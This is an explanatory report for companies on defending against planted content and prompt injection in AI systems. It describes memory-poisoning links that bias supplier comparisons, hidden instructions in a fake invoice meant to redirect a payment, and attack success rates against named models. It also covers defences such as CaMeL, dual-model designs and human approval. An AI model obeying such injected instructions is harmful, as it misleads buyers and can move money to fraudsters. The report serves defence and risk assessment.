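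For Relecloud to benefit, the assistant must accept the instruction and save it. The note must still be there weeks later, and the software must include it when the CFO asks about suppliers. It must then influence the assistant enough to change a comparison that also draws on prices, reviews and technical documents. Finally, the CFO and everyone else who approves the contract must rely on the result without checking it properly.

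Microsoft counted only the links, which are the first part of this chain. It did not report how many people clicked them, how many assistants saved a note or whether any purchase changed. Its evidence that the scenario "isn't a thought experiment" is therefore that people attempted it, not that it worked. Microsoft also says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot.

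Microsoft's total of 50 is also a count of different prompts, so it is a poor guide to how many people they reached. Suppose 1,000 people click the same button, the assistant saves the note for 300 of them, and 20 of those later ask about cloud suppliers. That would put 20 purchasing decisions at risk but add only one to Microsoft's total. A prompt that nobody clicked would also add one. Microsoft looked at links in email, so it could have missed buttons that appeared only on websites.

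The buttons could be worthwhile for companies even if they rarely work, since they cost almost nothing to add and one large contract would cover the cost of many failures. Companies could also use this method to tell an assistant to distrust a competitor, though Microsoft was counting promotional prompts and describes no such case.

The CFO would have trouble finding out what happened. The saved note may leave no link in the answer, and the CFO would have seen the blog post weeks earlier. A colleague who asked their own assistant the same question might see a different supplier ranked first, but would have no particular reason to ask.

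## Defences against planted content

To defend against planted claims, a company has to control which sources its AI tools use and check important claims against other sources. Filtering out commands doesn't stop planted claims, because a false report about a safety certificate, for example, contains no commands. If another company runs the tool, a business can only improve the information the tool finds and complain about bad answers.

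### Approved sources for important questions

A company can restrict its AI research tool to approved sources when a wrong answer would be expensive. The hotel group's finance team, for example, might compare payment providers using only regulators' registers, company filings and a few trade publications.

The closest experiment tested a blocklist, which allows everything except the listed sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight platforms that carry user-generated content, including Reddit and Wikipedia, and reran their 176 questions through Co-STORM. This shuts out comments planted there, but it also reduced the average number of pages retrieved per question from 12.5 to 10.2, because the agent didn't search for replacements.

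This lowered the reports' average quality score, which a language model assigned, only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, although the paper's abstract describes it as degrading the reports. The score may understate the loss, since it mostly reflects how well the agent writes and barely reflects whether first-hand experience is missing. A finance team comparing payment providers probably wouldn't miss Reddit much, but a traveller who wants to know whether a hotel is noisy would.

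Blocking whole platforms doesn't stop content planted on unlisted forums or hacked ordinary websites. An approved list has a similar weakness if it admits entire domains, because scammers have put false support numbers on university and government sites. A list of particular registers or sections of a site is safer but takes more work to maintain.

Excluding known bad sites from a model's search results may not keep their claims out of its answers. The Global Disinformation Index tested its own proposal for an exclusion list by giving Claude a list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false or contested claim hardly changed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect. Still, a claim can remain in the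 search results if other sites have repeated it, so the number of bad links removed is a poor measure of how well an exclusion list works.

### Screening pages and finished reports

A company can also let its tool search widely and then screen the results, for example by asking a second model whether each page looks manipulated. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls this would take, but did not report how many planted passages it would catch. For every 1,000 questions put to the agent STORM, screening all the pages would take about 28,400 extra calls, and screening only user-generated pages about 5,300. Across the three agents they tested, screening all the pages would add 33–61% to model calls, and screening only user-generated pages 7–11%.

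Another method, which needs less computing power, is to check for unnatural writing. Some older attacks on retrieval used garbled strings of words, which a small language model predicts poorly. Zhang and colleagues tried three such detectors on 300 planted snippets and 300 genuine ones. The best scored 0.675 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The planted text was more predictable than the genuine text because a model had written it in fluent prose, so a filter that discarded awkward writing would have removed real customers' comments and kept the advertisements.

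Checking the finished report didn't help either. Reports containing a planted product closely resembled clean reports on the same question, since the attack usually changed only a sentence or two. The test was somewhat biased against this defence, because Zhang and colleagues' baseline compared clean reports on different questions within a topic, which naturally differ more than two reports on one question. But a real company has no clean copy to compare with, and checking overall similarity is a poor way to find one false sentence.

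### Checking that sources are independent

A second source is only useful if its author didn't get the claim from the first. This matters because fake agreement is effective. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the attacker's choice about twice as often when three planted sources seemed to agree as when there was only one planted source.

Suppose a research agent tells the water company's buyer that three sources report that Ostrel Valves has lost its certificate. The buyer should open all three and check where each author got the information. If a forum post cites a trade notice, and the notice cites a news page that names no source, the buyer has one unsupported claim. The body that issued the certificate can settle the question, however many articles repeat the claim.

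This check takes perhaps half an hour, which is reasonable for a contract but too long for a lunch booking. It can fail when the attacker invents separate evidence for each page. In a data void, there may also be no honest second source. Guerra and colleagues raise this problem about automated systems that compare sources.

The wording of the question makes some difference. When Guerra and colleagues added two phrases from the planted page to a neutral question, the page appeared in ChatGPT's answers for 22 of 56 topics, up from 16. The increases for Gemini and Sonar Pro were smaller. So the buyer would do better to ask which safety certificates Ostrel holds than to repeat the details of a rumour.

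### Bank details and telephone numbers

Some facts are too risky to take from an AI answer. A finance team should pay suppliers using bank details from its own verified records, and confirm any change by calling a number it already had, because a fraudulent email or web page announcing a change would give the fraudster's number.

This rule works even if nobody notices the planted text. The traveller who called a fake Royal Caribbean number would also have been protected if he had used the number on his booking documents. The rule requires a phone call and sometimes delays a payment. It fails if the original record was wrong, so somebody has to verify a new supplier's details carefully before the first payment.

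### Controlling a company's own documents

A company that offers an AI system to others can decide what goes into the document store and the training files. The table lists four controls for the hotel group's booking assistant. The case for them rests mostly on how the attacks work, because researchers have tested attacks on document stores much more than they have tested ordinary office procedures.

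| Control | What it prevents | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only named staff can add documents | Reviews, support tickets and suppliers' files entering the store automatically | Slower updates | A staff member adds a convincing forgery |
| The system records who supplied each document, when and from where | Losing track of what else came from a bad source | Some set-up work, especially for old files | A document with a known origin can still be false |
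| A second person approves changes to prices, refund terms and safety information | A forged notice replacing the real policy | Staff time | The reviewer approves it without checking the signed original |
| Staff check fine-tuning data by source and store it in separate batches | One bad batch spoiling every later version of the model | Less training data | A poisoned example looks harmless |

The second review can be limited to edits that affect money or safety. If staff make 300 changes a month and 30 of them fall into that group, spending ten minutes on each takes five hours a month. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on catching a fake policy update, which models tend to accept because real policies do change.

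The group can keep guest reviews in a separate store, labelled as opinions. The assistant could then use them to answer questions about breakfast but not about refunds.

Facts that may change, or that outsiders may have supplied, belong in documents rather than in fine-tuning data, because staff can delete a false sentence from a document and rebuild the index. Testing the fine-tuned model with ordinary questions is worthwhile but won't reveal a backdoor.

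### Questions for a model supplier

DFRLab expects open models and smaller developers' models to be the most exposed to planted training data, because their makers are more likely to use public archives and less likely to filter them rigorously. This is a reason to question small suppliers about their training data rather than reject them all. The developers of TildeOpen, an open model, blocked the Pravda network, for example.

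The hotel group could ask a supplier:

- which public archives its training data came from, and which domains it removed
- whether it can block a website when the model answers, and how soon the block takes effect
- how long its search tool keeps copies of deleted pages
- how it handles reports of false answers, and whether customers can see the logs
- who pays if the model makes a false and damaging statement about another company.

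*Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), by two lawyers at White & Case, notes that business customers already demand that suppliers' contracts cover them against defamation claims.

The group can test a website block in an afternoon, but it can't verify most of what a supplier says about training data. It should also ask for results on tests that resemble its own use, because a model that recognises Kremlin narratives may still treat a fake hotel review as genuine. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with 75 questions on Russian propaganda in three languages, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. Claude models came first and Mistral's were in the bottom third. A Claude model also graded the answers, although disinformation experts validated its grading. A buyer would want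 another grader to confirm the ranking, though Claude's role doesn't prove bias.

### Admitting that the sources are too thin

When an assistant finds a data void, it can reply that it has not found enough reliable sources and pass the question to a person. Guerra and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants signal uncertainty more strongly and add warnings to claims with little support. In their experiment, most answers that drew on the planted pages gave no warning.

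A simple version would count the independent sources behind a claim. For the hotel group's own cancellation terms, one approved document is enough. For a claim about another company, the assistant might need two sources with different owners, or one official register. Where possible, the software that prepares the context should do the counting, because a persuasive page can lead the model to accept a claim with too few sources.

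Nobody has established the right threshold. Three fake pages will meet one that is too low, but one that is too high will make the assistant refuse to discuss real firms that few people have written about, which hurts small suppliers. The group could start by applying it to questions about safety, money and other companies' reputations, then check how many of the refusals were justified.

### Auditing what outside assistants tell customers

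A company mentioned in answers from other companies' AI tools first has to find out what those answers contain. In a guide co-written for the law firm Reed Smith, Hung recommends listing the web pages that describe the brand, asking several assistants a set of prepared questions, recording the answers, correcting the sources and testing again. The advice is sound because it doesn't depend on any theory of how to optimise content for AI tools.

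The hotel group should settle on its questions before looking at any answers. Most should be ordinary questions about phone numbers, prices and refunds, with a few about rumours. The group should ask each question in a new conversation with memory switched off, and save the full answer with the date, the exact wording of the question and the name of the product. It should test the apps its guests use, since an API version may behave differently, an objection AI companies raised after the Demos audit.

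A written coding rule prevents people from changing their minds about what counts as an error. The group could use these categories:

- **False:** the answer states something untrue about the group as fact.
- **Repeated with a warning:** the answer includes the false claim but tells the reader to doubt it.
- **Bad source only:** the answer is correct but links to a page that contains a false claim.
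- **Missing:** the answer omits a fact the guest needs.
- **Correct.**

Only the first category should count towards the headline error rate, with the others reported separately. Two people should code the same sample of answers without seeing each other's decisions. If they often disagree, the rule needs clearer wording.

### Reading a 3% error rate

Suppose the group asks four assistants the same 40 questions in English, five times each. That produces 40 × 4 × 5 = 800 answers. If 24 of them are false, the error rate is 3%.

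If all 800 answers were independent, a standard calculation (the Wilson 95% interval) would put the underlying rate between about 2.0% and 4.4%, but they aren't. If the web contains a false phone number for one hotel, all 20 answers about that number are more likely to be wrong, so asking the same question again provides less new information than asking a different one.

A common correction estimates how many independent answers the audit is worth:

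effective answers = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the total number of answers, m is the number of answers per question, and ρ measures how alike the answers to one question are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. The group doesn't know ρ in advance. As a rough guide, Guerra and colleagues found that 36.6% of the variation they couldn't otherwise explain came from differences between topics. With ρ = 0.366, the formula gives 800 / (1 + 19 × 0.366), or about 101 answers.

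| How alike the answers to one question are (ρ) | Effective answers | Plausible range for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 2.0–4.4% |
| 0.1 | 276 | 1.5–5.7% |
| 0.366 | 101 | 1.0–8.4% |
| 1 | 40 | 0.6–13.6% |

The third row is only an illustration. Guerra and colleagues measured whether planted pages appeared, not whether answers were false, and their statistical model uses a different scale for similarity from the one this formula strictly needs, so the group should estimate ρ from its own results. The table still shows why a fall from 3% to 1.5% next month might mean very little.

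If the group wants a more precise average, adding questions helps more than adding runs. Repeated runs help catch errors that appear only some of the time, but five runs still have about a 77% chance of missing an error that appears in one answer out of 20.

The average also doesn't show which questions produce the errors, which is the most useful information. If 20 of the 24 false answers come from one question about a hotel's phone number, which every assistant got wrong every time, the other 39 questions have an error rate of only 0.5%, but every guest who asks for that number gets a wrong one. The group should then fix the source of the wrong number first. If the 24 errors are scattered across 20 questions, no single correction will help much.

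The 3% applies to the questions the group chose, which may not be the ones guests ask. If many guests speak Spanish, the group should test another 800 answers in Spanish and report the results separately, because a combined average could hide a serious problem in one language.

### Official pages that fill data voids

The audit may show that an assistant used a bad page because there was no good one. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov and colleagues, mainly showed that chatbots cited Pravda mostly where other coverage was scarce. It is reasonable to infer that publishing the missing information could help, though the study didn't test whether a new page would displace an old one.

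Ostrel could publish a dated page naming its current safety certificate, with a link to the issuer's register. A company with no telephone support should say so on its contact page, so that a scammer's number isn't the only answer available. A firm that buys a brand should keep the old website running and explain there who now sells the products. These pages should be written in customers' own words and in each language the company's customers use. They also need to be open to the crawlers behind the assistants the company cares about.

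Outdated pages can do as much harm as missing ones. Hung describes a marketing agency's study in which AI systems repeated performance figures that a brand had retired years before. The figures came from a reseller's blog post about 15 years old. A company can correct its own site immediately, but it may have to persuade resellers and directories to change theirs. Reseller contracts that require such corrections make this easier.

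There is good evidence that a page's location matters. Guerra and colleagues put some of their test pages on new domains and submitted them to Google by hand. These appeared in 42.9% of ChatGPT's answers, 30.2% of Sonar Pro's and 14.3% of Gemini's, while unsubmitted pages on new domains never appeared. On the established domain, Google indexed new pages within two days, but AI companies' crawlers took ten days to find them. Ostrel should therefore put its certificate page on its existing website, submit it to search engines and wait a couple of weeks before repeating the audit.

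### Tested advice and marketing claims

Advice about how to write for AI tools has much weaker support. Hung's guide recommends adding a file called llm.txt to direct AI crawlers but gives no evidence that they use it. It also claims that 82% of the links AI tools cite come from "earned media" (coverage a company didn't pay for) but doesn't name the study behind the figure. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that a publicity campaign would correct a false answer.

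Guerra and colleagues tested some of the usual writing advice by comparing about 900 pages that ChatGPT had retrieved with about 4,150 relevant pages that it hadn't. The odds of retrieval were 2.26 times as high for pages with accurate technical terms and 2.11 times as high for pages with statistics near the top. Pages with sections in plain language were less likely to be cited.

These are correlations from deliberately obscure research questions, so they are not a reason for a hotel to make its cancellation terms harder to read. Statistics may be more common on pages that were useful anyway. In the second test, the data-void experiment, five recommended features made no detectable difference. The experiment was large enough to rule out a doubling of the odds, but not a smaller benefit. Anyone selling a much larger effect should be able to show a comparison with untreated pages over many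 runs.

### Reporting a false answer

A company can report a false claim to the website that hosts it, the search engine that lists it and the provider of the assistant that repeats it. The report to the website is the most valuable, because removing the original page can eventually affect every assistant. The company can use its audit results as evidence, since "Eleven of 20 answers gave this number, from this page" is harder to dismiss as unreproducible than one screenshot.

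Reports can take a long time to get results, even when a lawyer sends them. Two German publishing companies complained to Google on February 2, 2026 about AI Overviews that accused them of dubious practices. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that Google replied the same day that it couldn't process the complaint by email and referred them to an online form, which they then submitted. A similar summary appeared eight days later, and Google asked for more information on February 24. A company should use the official form from the start and keep copies of all correspondence and summaries in case the dispute goes to court.

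### Legal claims in Germany

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich granted the publishers a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court also ordered Google to pay 80% of the costs. The judgment is not final, and Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle.

German courts had long held a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. But the Munich court held that an AI Overview is Google's own statement. According to PPC Land, the court gave three main reasons. The overview summarised the results in its own words and structure. It also linked the publishers to subscription scams, which none of its sources did. Finally, if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since no website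 had made the false claim.

The court also rejected Google's argument that users know they should check AI answers. It saw no reason for a reader to doubt a self-contained answer that carried no warning.

Other German courts have moved in the same direction on different legal grounds. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Frankfurt court accepted the principle but dismissed the case because the summary was not false. The Hamm ruling can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which may settle the matter for the whole country.

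The Munich case would have been harder for Ostrel if the false claim had come from grooming. If somebody had published a fake news story about Ostrel's certificate, an AI Overview that repeated it would not have invented anything, and Ostrel could in theory have sued the story's publisher. The court also thought Google could have checked its overview against the cited pages, but that check would not have caught a lie that the pages contained. Ostrel would have had to rely mainly on the argument that Google had restated the claim in its own words.

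Vetrugno argues that any company that uses a generative system to deal with the public is now responsible for what the system produces. This goes further than the Munich ruling, which concerned a company that built its system and controls its algorithms. A hotel with a licensed chatbot is in a different position, though relying on that difference as a defence would be unwise.

### Legal claims in the United States

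A defamation claimant in the US generally has to prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact to someone else, was at fault and harmed the claimant's reputation. Early results favoured AI developers, according to *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The only person who read the false answer was a journalist who had the real court document, had seen warnings about errors and soon realised that the answer was wrong. Walters also testified that he had suffered no actual damages. The ruling is therefore a limited guide to cases where a customer believes a false answer and takes their business elsewhere.

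Google's AI Overview falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued Wolf River Electric, a solar company in the state. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that, according to the company's complaint, former customers said they had cancelled contracts after finding such claims through Google. Wolf River sued Google and is seeking between $110 million and $210 million. In January 2026 a federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court.

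A private company usually has to show only that the developer was negligent, while a public figure must show that the developer knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge nevertheless refused to dismiss a case that a public figure, the activist Robby Starbuck, brought against Google over false accusations of sexual assault and other claims. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge relied on ordinary defamation law and left the new questions about AI for later. The ruling lets Starbuck try to prove his case but doesn't find Google liable.

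There are still few precedents. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a June 2026 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted nine US lawsuits of this kind. The two newest accuse AI systems of overstating allegations in real documents, which is closer to a newspaper misreading a source than to inventing a story.

Planted text could also make it harder to hold an AI developer liable for an accusation its model repeats. Section 230, a US law, protects website operators from liability for content that somebody else provides. Whether it covers AI answers is unsettled. A developer would have trouble arguing that someone else provided an accusation its model invented, but would have a better argument if the model had closely repeated a planted article.

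A company with a possible claim should notify the developer promptly, because a warning may help to show fault if the same false answer appears again, though it can't prove that the developer knew about the error before receiving the warning. The company should also ask customers why they cancelled and keep their replies, because a screenshot alone doesn't prove a loss. If Ostrel can identify whoever published the false report, a claim against that person may be simpler than one against an AI company, and getting the page taken down would help with every assistant that uses it.

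## Defences against prompt manipulation

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised companies to design their systems assuming that some prompt injections will succeed. Programmers can fully prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands apart from data. A language model can't keep them apart, so training, labels and filters can make it less likely to follow an injected instruction but can't eliminate the risk.

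SQL injection took a long time to become rare, even though programmers had a complete fix. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on poorly protected databases. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

A company can plan for prompt manipulation by assuming an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call, then working out the worst possible result. If the company can't accept that result, it should remove the tool that makes it possible or not use a model for that job.

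### Training models to rank instructions

Developers teach a model to put the operator's instructions first by showing it conversations in which, for example, a retrieved web page contradicts the operator, and rewarding it for ignoring the page. OpenAI also has a model, GPT-Red, that generates attacks automatically.

This training works much better against direct attacks, which come from users, than against indirect ones, which are planted in text the model reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026 about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks, the average success rate was 3.77%, about 75 times as high. A company whose assistant reads email should therefore look for the indirect figure, even if a supplier advertises the direct one.

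The success rate of prompt manipulation also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card (safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Later models have done better. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) quotes success rates of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8 for attacks that adapted to the model in coding tasks.

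A company can help the model resist manipulation by marking which text came from outside, or by repeating the user's request after that text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on simulated banking, office chat and travel tasks, while a second model kept revising the attacks. Repeating the request cut the attack success rate on GPT-5.4-mini from 8.7% to 2.1% without reducing the number of tasks the model completed. On the older GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell only from 52.4% to 40.4%. Repeating the request costs almost nothing, so it is worth doing, but it can't adequately protect a weak model.

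### What a low rate means over many attempts

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n attempts fail.

| Published rate for one attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
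|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol, direct) | 0.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect) | 31.9% | 97.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 17.8% (Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer) | 85.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The last row also shows where the formula goes wrong. Anthropic measured a 78.6% success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Independent attempts would need a success rate of only about 0.77% each to produce 78.6%. The formula probably fails because some test scenarios are easy to attack and others resist repeated attempts, so using an average rate overstates how effective repeated attempts are.

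The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures is more likely to succeed with each attempt. None of these rates is the probability of a real breach, which depends on who attacks and what the assistant can do. But sending the hotel group's finance team 100 emails costs an attacker almost nothing, so a rate of 3.77% is far too high for an assistant that can pay invoices on its own.

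### Filters

An input filter screens text before the assistant reads it, and an output filter checks what the assistant is about to write or send. Many of these filters are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) showed that attackers who adapt to a filter can defeat many published filters.

Filters can also remove text the assistant needs. With GPT-5.4-mini and no attack under way, Ma and colleagues found that a filter called PIGuard cut the share of completed tasks from 77.2% to 47.4%, while Meta's PromptGuard didn't reduce it. A buyer should therefore test a filter on a few weeks of the company's own email and count the genuine messages it blocks.

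Even a good filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the hotel group receives 10,000 emails a month, of which five contain injections. A filter that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless emails will raise about 104 alarms. Only four will be real, so staff will soon stop reading the alarms carefully.

David C particularly warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an instruction can be reworded endlessly. He also warns against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. Filters are still useful for catching crude attacks and alerting a company that someone is attempting them, and simple classifiers add little or no delay, according to *AttriGuard* (2026). But researchers got EchoLeak past the filters Microsoft had on Copilot's inputs and outputs, so a company shouldn't rely on filters to protect anything as important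 as its payroll.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

The security principle of least privilege requires giving each program only the access its job needs. For assistants, David C recommends a stricter version that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the hotel group isn't allowed to open the hotel group's payroll file, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to open it either.

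Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is more permissive. It allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes text that an outsider could have written
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have a person, or another reliable check, approving what it does.

Meta's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but covers more, because its third property includes changing things as well as sending data out. An assistant that pays a fraudulent invoice can have all three of Meta's properties even if it leaks no data.

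Meta describes three ways to fix an email assistant that has all three properties. The assistant can read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send messages only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. For example, the agent could search the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before opening any internal files.

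Meta's rule leaves some attacks possible. An assistant that reads outside pages and private files but can't send anything could still follow a hidden instruction to drop Ostrel Valves from a shortlist. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an answer. Under David C's stricter version, the assistant wouldn't have the private files either, but it would be much less useful to a buyer who wants to compare Ostrel's offer with past contracts.

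### Separating the reader from the part that acts

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs. The table adapts their examples to the hotel group.

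| Design | How it works | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A chatbot sends a guest a link to their latest booking | Get it to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model settles its list of actions before reading outside text | An assistant emails today's schedule to a manager | Change what the email contains |
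| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | An assistant finds this month's invoices | Get a false document counted as an invoice |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | An assistant finds an address in an email and uses it without the planning model reading the email | Supply a false address |
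| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before the software touches outside text | An assistant fetches, formats and sends a report | Change the report's contents |
| Context minimisation | Software turns the customer's message into a database search, then removes the message before the model writes its reply | A chatbot quotes a room rate | Influence the search, but not how the model words the offer |

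The last design would have helped the car dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for a dollar, because it would have removed the customer's persuasive message before the model wrote the reply.

In the dual design, text from outside never enters the planning model's context, so that model can't follow any instructions in it. The planning model refers to the text only by a label. For example, it can output a command for the software to put the contents of item 1 in the address field.

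### CaMeL and its costs

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich turned the code-then-execute design into a working system called CaMeL. Suppose an employee at the hotel group asks it to prepare payment for today's linen invoice.

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and creates the payment.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. To get the amount, it gives the email to a second model that has no tools.
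3. The software records that the amount came from an outside email, and keeps track of anything it calculates from that amount.
4. Before each action, it checks a written policy. The policy might require the payee's account number to come from the company's own records.

If the email contains an instruction to open the payroll file, nothing happens, because the program has no step that opens it.

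Ma and colleagues measured how much useful work CaMeL prevents. The task columns below come from runs without an attack, and the attack columns from runs in which a second model revised the attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
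| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

For every 1,000 tasks like these, a company using GPT-5.4-mini would have 526 completed instead of 772, leaving staff with 246 more to do. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted most attacks, so its users would give up 298 completed tasks per 1,000 for a small drop in the average rate of successful attacks. That could still be worthwhile if a single successful attack would be disastrous.

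The losses are larger than Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' analysis suggests. They thought an email assistant could plan its actions in advance with little loss of usefulness, because the right sequence of steps rarely depends on what an email contains. But CaMeL's planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output without having seen an example. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that the system needed a description of each tool's output format to work reasonably well. Writing those descriptions is a modest job, and a company has to do it only once for a given set of tools. Ma and colleagues also tested mostly small, cheap models, and stronger ones might write better programs.

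CaMeL is also slower and more expensive to run. *CapLite* (2026) reports that CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, against 28,000 for an undefended agent, and that 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. In *AttriGuard*'s tests, CaMeL took an average of 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash. That is acceptable for processing invoices overnight but not for a guest waiting in a chat window. Both papers propose rival defences, so their researchers had a reason to highlight how slow and expensive CaMeL is.

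Agents that operate a computer through its screen may need further checks, because an attacker can fake what appears there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a run of 17 tasks cost $5.40 in model fees with CaMeL alone and $18.37 with the most expensive added check.

A cheaper system, Progent, limits which tools an agent may call for a given request. With GPT-5.4-mini it completed 73.7% of tasks and let through 1.5% of attacks. These results look much better than CaMeL's, but Ma and colleagues also tried Progent with GPT-4o-mini on more open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks, where completion fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. Strict limits do little harm when the work is predictable, but they can make an agent nearly useless when it has to decide what to do as it goes along.

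### When the attacker supplies a false fact

CaMeL can stop an email from adding a new action, but it can't check whether an account number in the email is correct. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that 23.1% of attacks using false data instead of instructions succeeded against CaMeL with its normal policies. Stricter tracking, which also followed indirect influences on a value, reduced this to zero. But this tracking depends on precise policies, and complete ones are much harder to write for a real company than for a test.

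The risk of a successful attack also depends on how much a request leaves to outside text. In tests by Ma and colleagues on undefended GPT-5.4-mini, attacks succeeded in 3.9% of cases when the user had specified the action and all its details, 8.8% when the user named the action but left details such as the payee or amount to a document, and 33.3% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document required. The last group had only 24 cases.

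The instruction "Pay the attached bill" belongs in the middle group. An employee can make it safer by naming the supplier and the order number, but a better defence is to build the system so that it never takes the payee from the bill.

### Approval by a person

Companies often plan to have an employee approve risky actions. This helps only if the employee can see what each action will do and has time to think about it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful person can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Checking is harder with a voice assistant, because few people want to listen to a whole email read aloud.

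The approval screen should show the action itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends showing reviewers the action's proposed effect, what it will change and where anything will be sent. Ordinary software should take those details from the actual request. If the model writes the description, a hidden instruction can make it describe a payment to a stranger as the monthly linen bill.

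Skipping approval for an assistant's messages to colleagues is risky, even though nothing leaves the company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker may want the assistant to ask a colleague to approve something dangerous or ignore a security alert. A request from a trusted employee's account would be very convincing.

Approvals should also be rare. An employee who confirms 200 harmless actions a day will probably confirm a harmful one too, so it is better to ban some actions, allow safe ones automatically and save approval for the few that need judgement.

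### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose the hotel group first builds its invoice assistant the easy way, with one model that reads the finance mailbox, opens attachments, looks up suppliers and sends payments through the bank. This assistant has all three properties in Meta's rule. An outsider emails a fake linen invoice with hidden instructions to pay £18,000 to a new account. If the model follows them, the group loses the money.

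The group can redesign the system so that money doesn't move even when the model obeys every word of the email.

1. **A reading model handles one email at a time.** It has no tools, memory or access to other files. It fills in a form with a supplier number, an order number, an invoice number, a date and an amount.
2. **Ordinary software checks the form.** It rejects anything that isn't a valid number or date, so no sentence from the email can get through. The form has no field for a bank account.
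3. **The software compares the form with the group's own records.** There must be an open purchase order, the hotel must have confirmed delivery, the amount must fit the order, and nobody may have paid the invoice already.
4. **The software drafts a payment.** It takes the account number from the verified supplier file. Its bank login can create drafts but can't release them.
5. **A finance employee releases the payment in the bank's own system.** The employee sees the supplier, account, amount and order, all from company records. The bank also enforces a list of approved payees and a daily limit.

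No model that reads incoming email also has access to the business's bank accounts. Staff change a supplier's bank details through a separate process and call the supplier on a number they already had.

| What the email tells the model to do | Original assistant | Redesigned system |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a new account | May send the money | Has nowhere to enter the account |
| Raise a £1,800 bill to £18,000 | May pay it | Finds that the amount exceeds the order and alerts an employee |
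| Pay the same invoice again | May pay it | Finds the earlier payment and stops |
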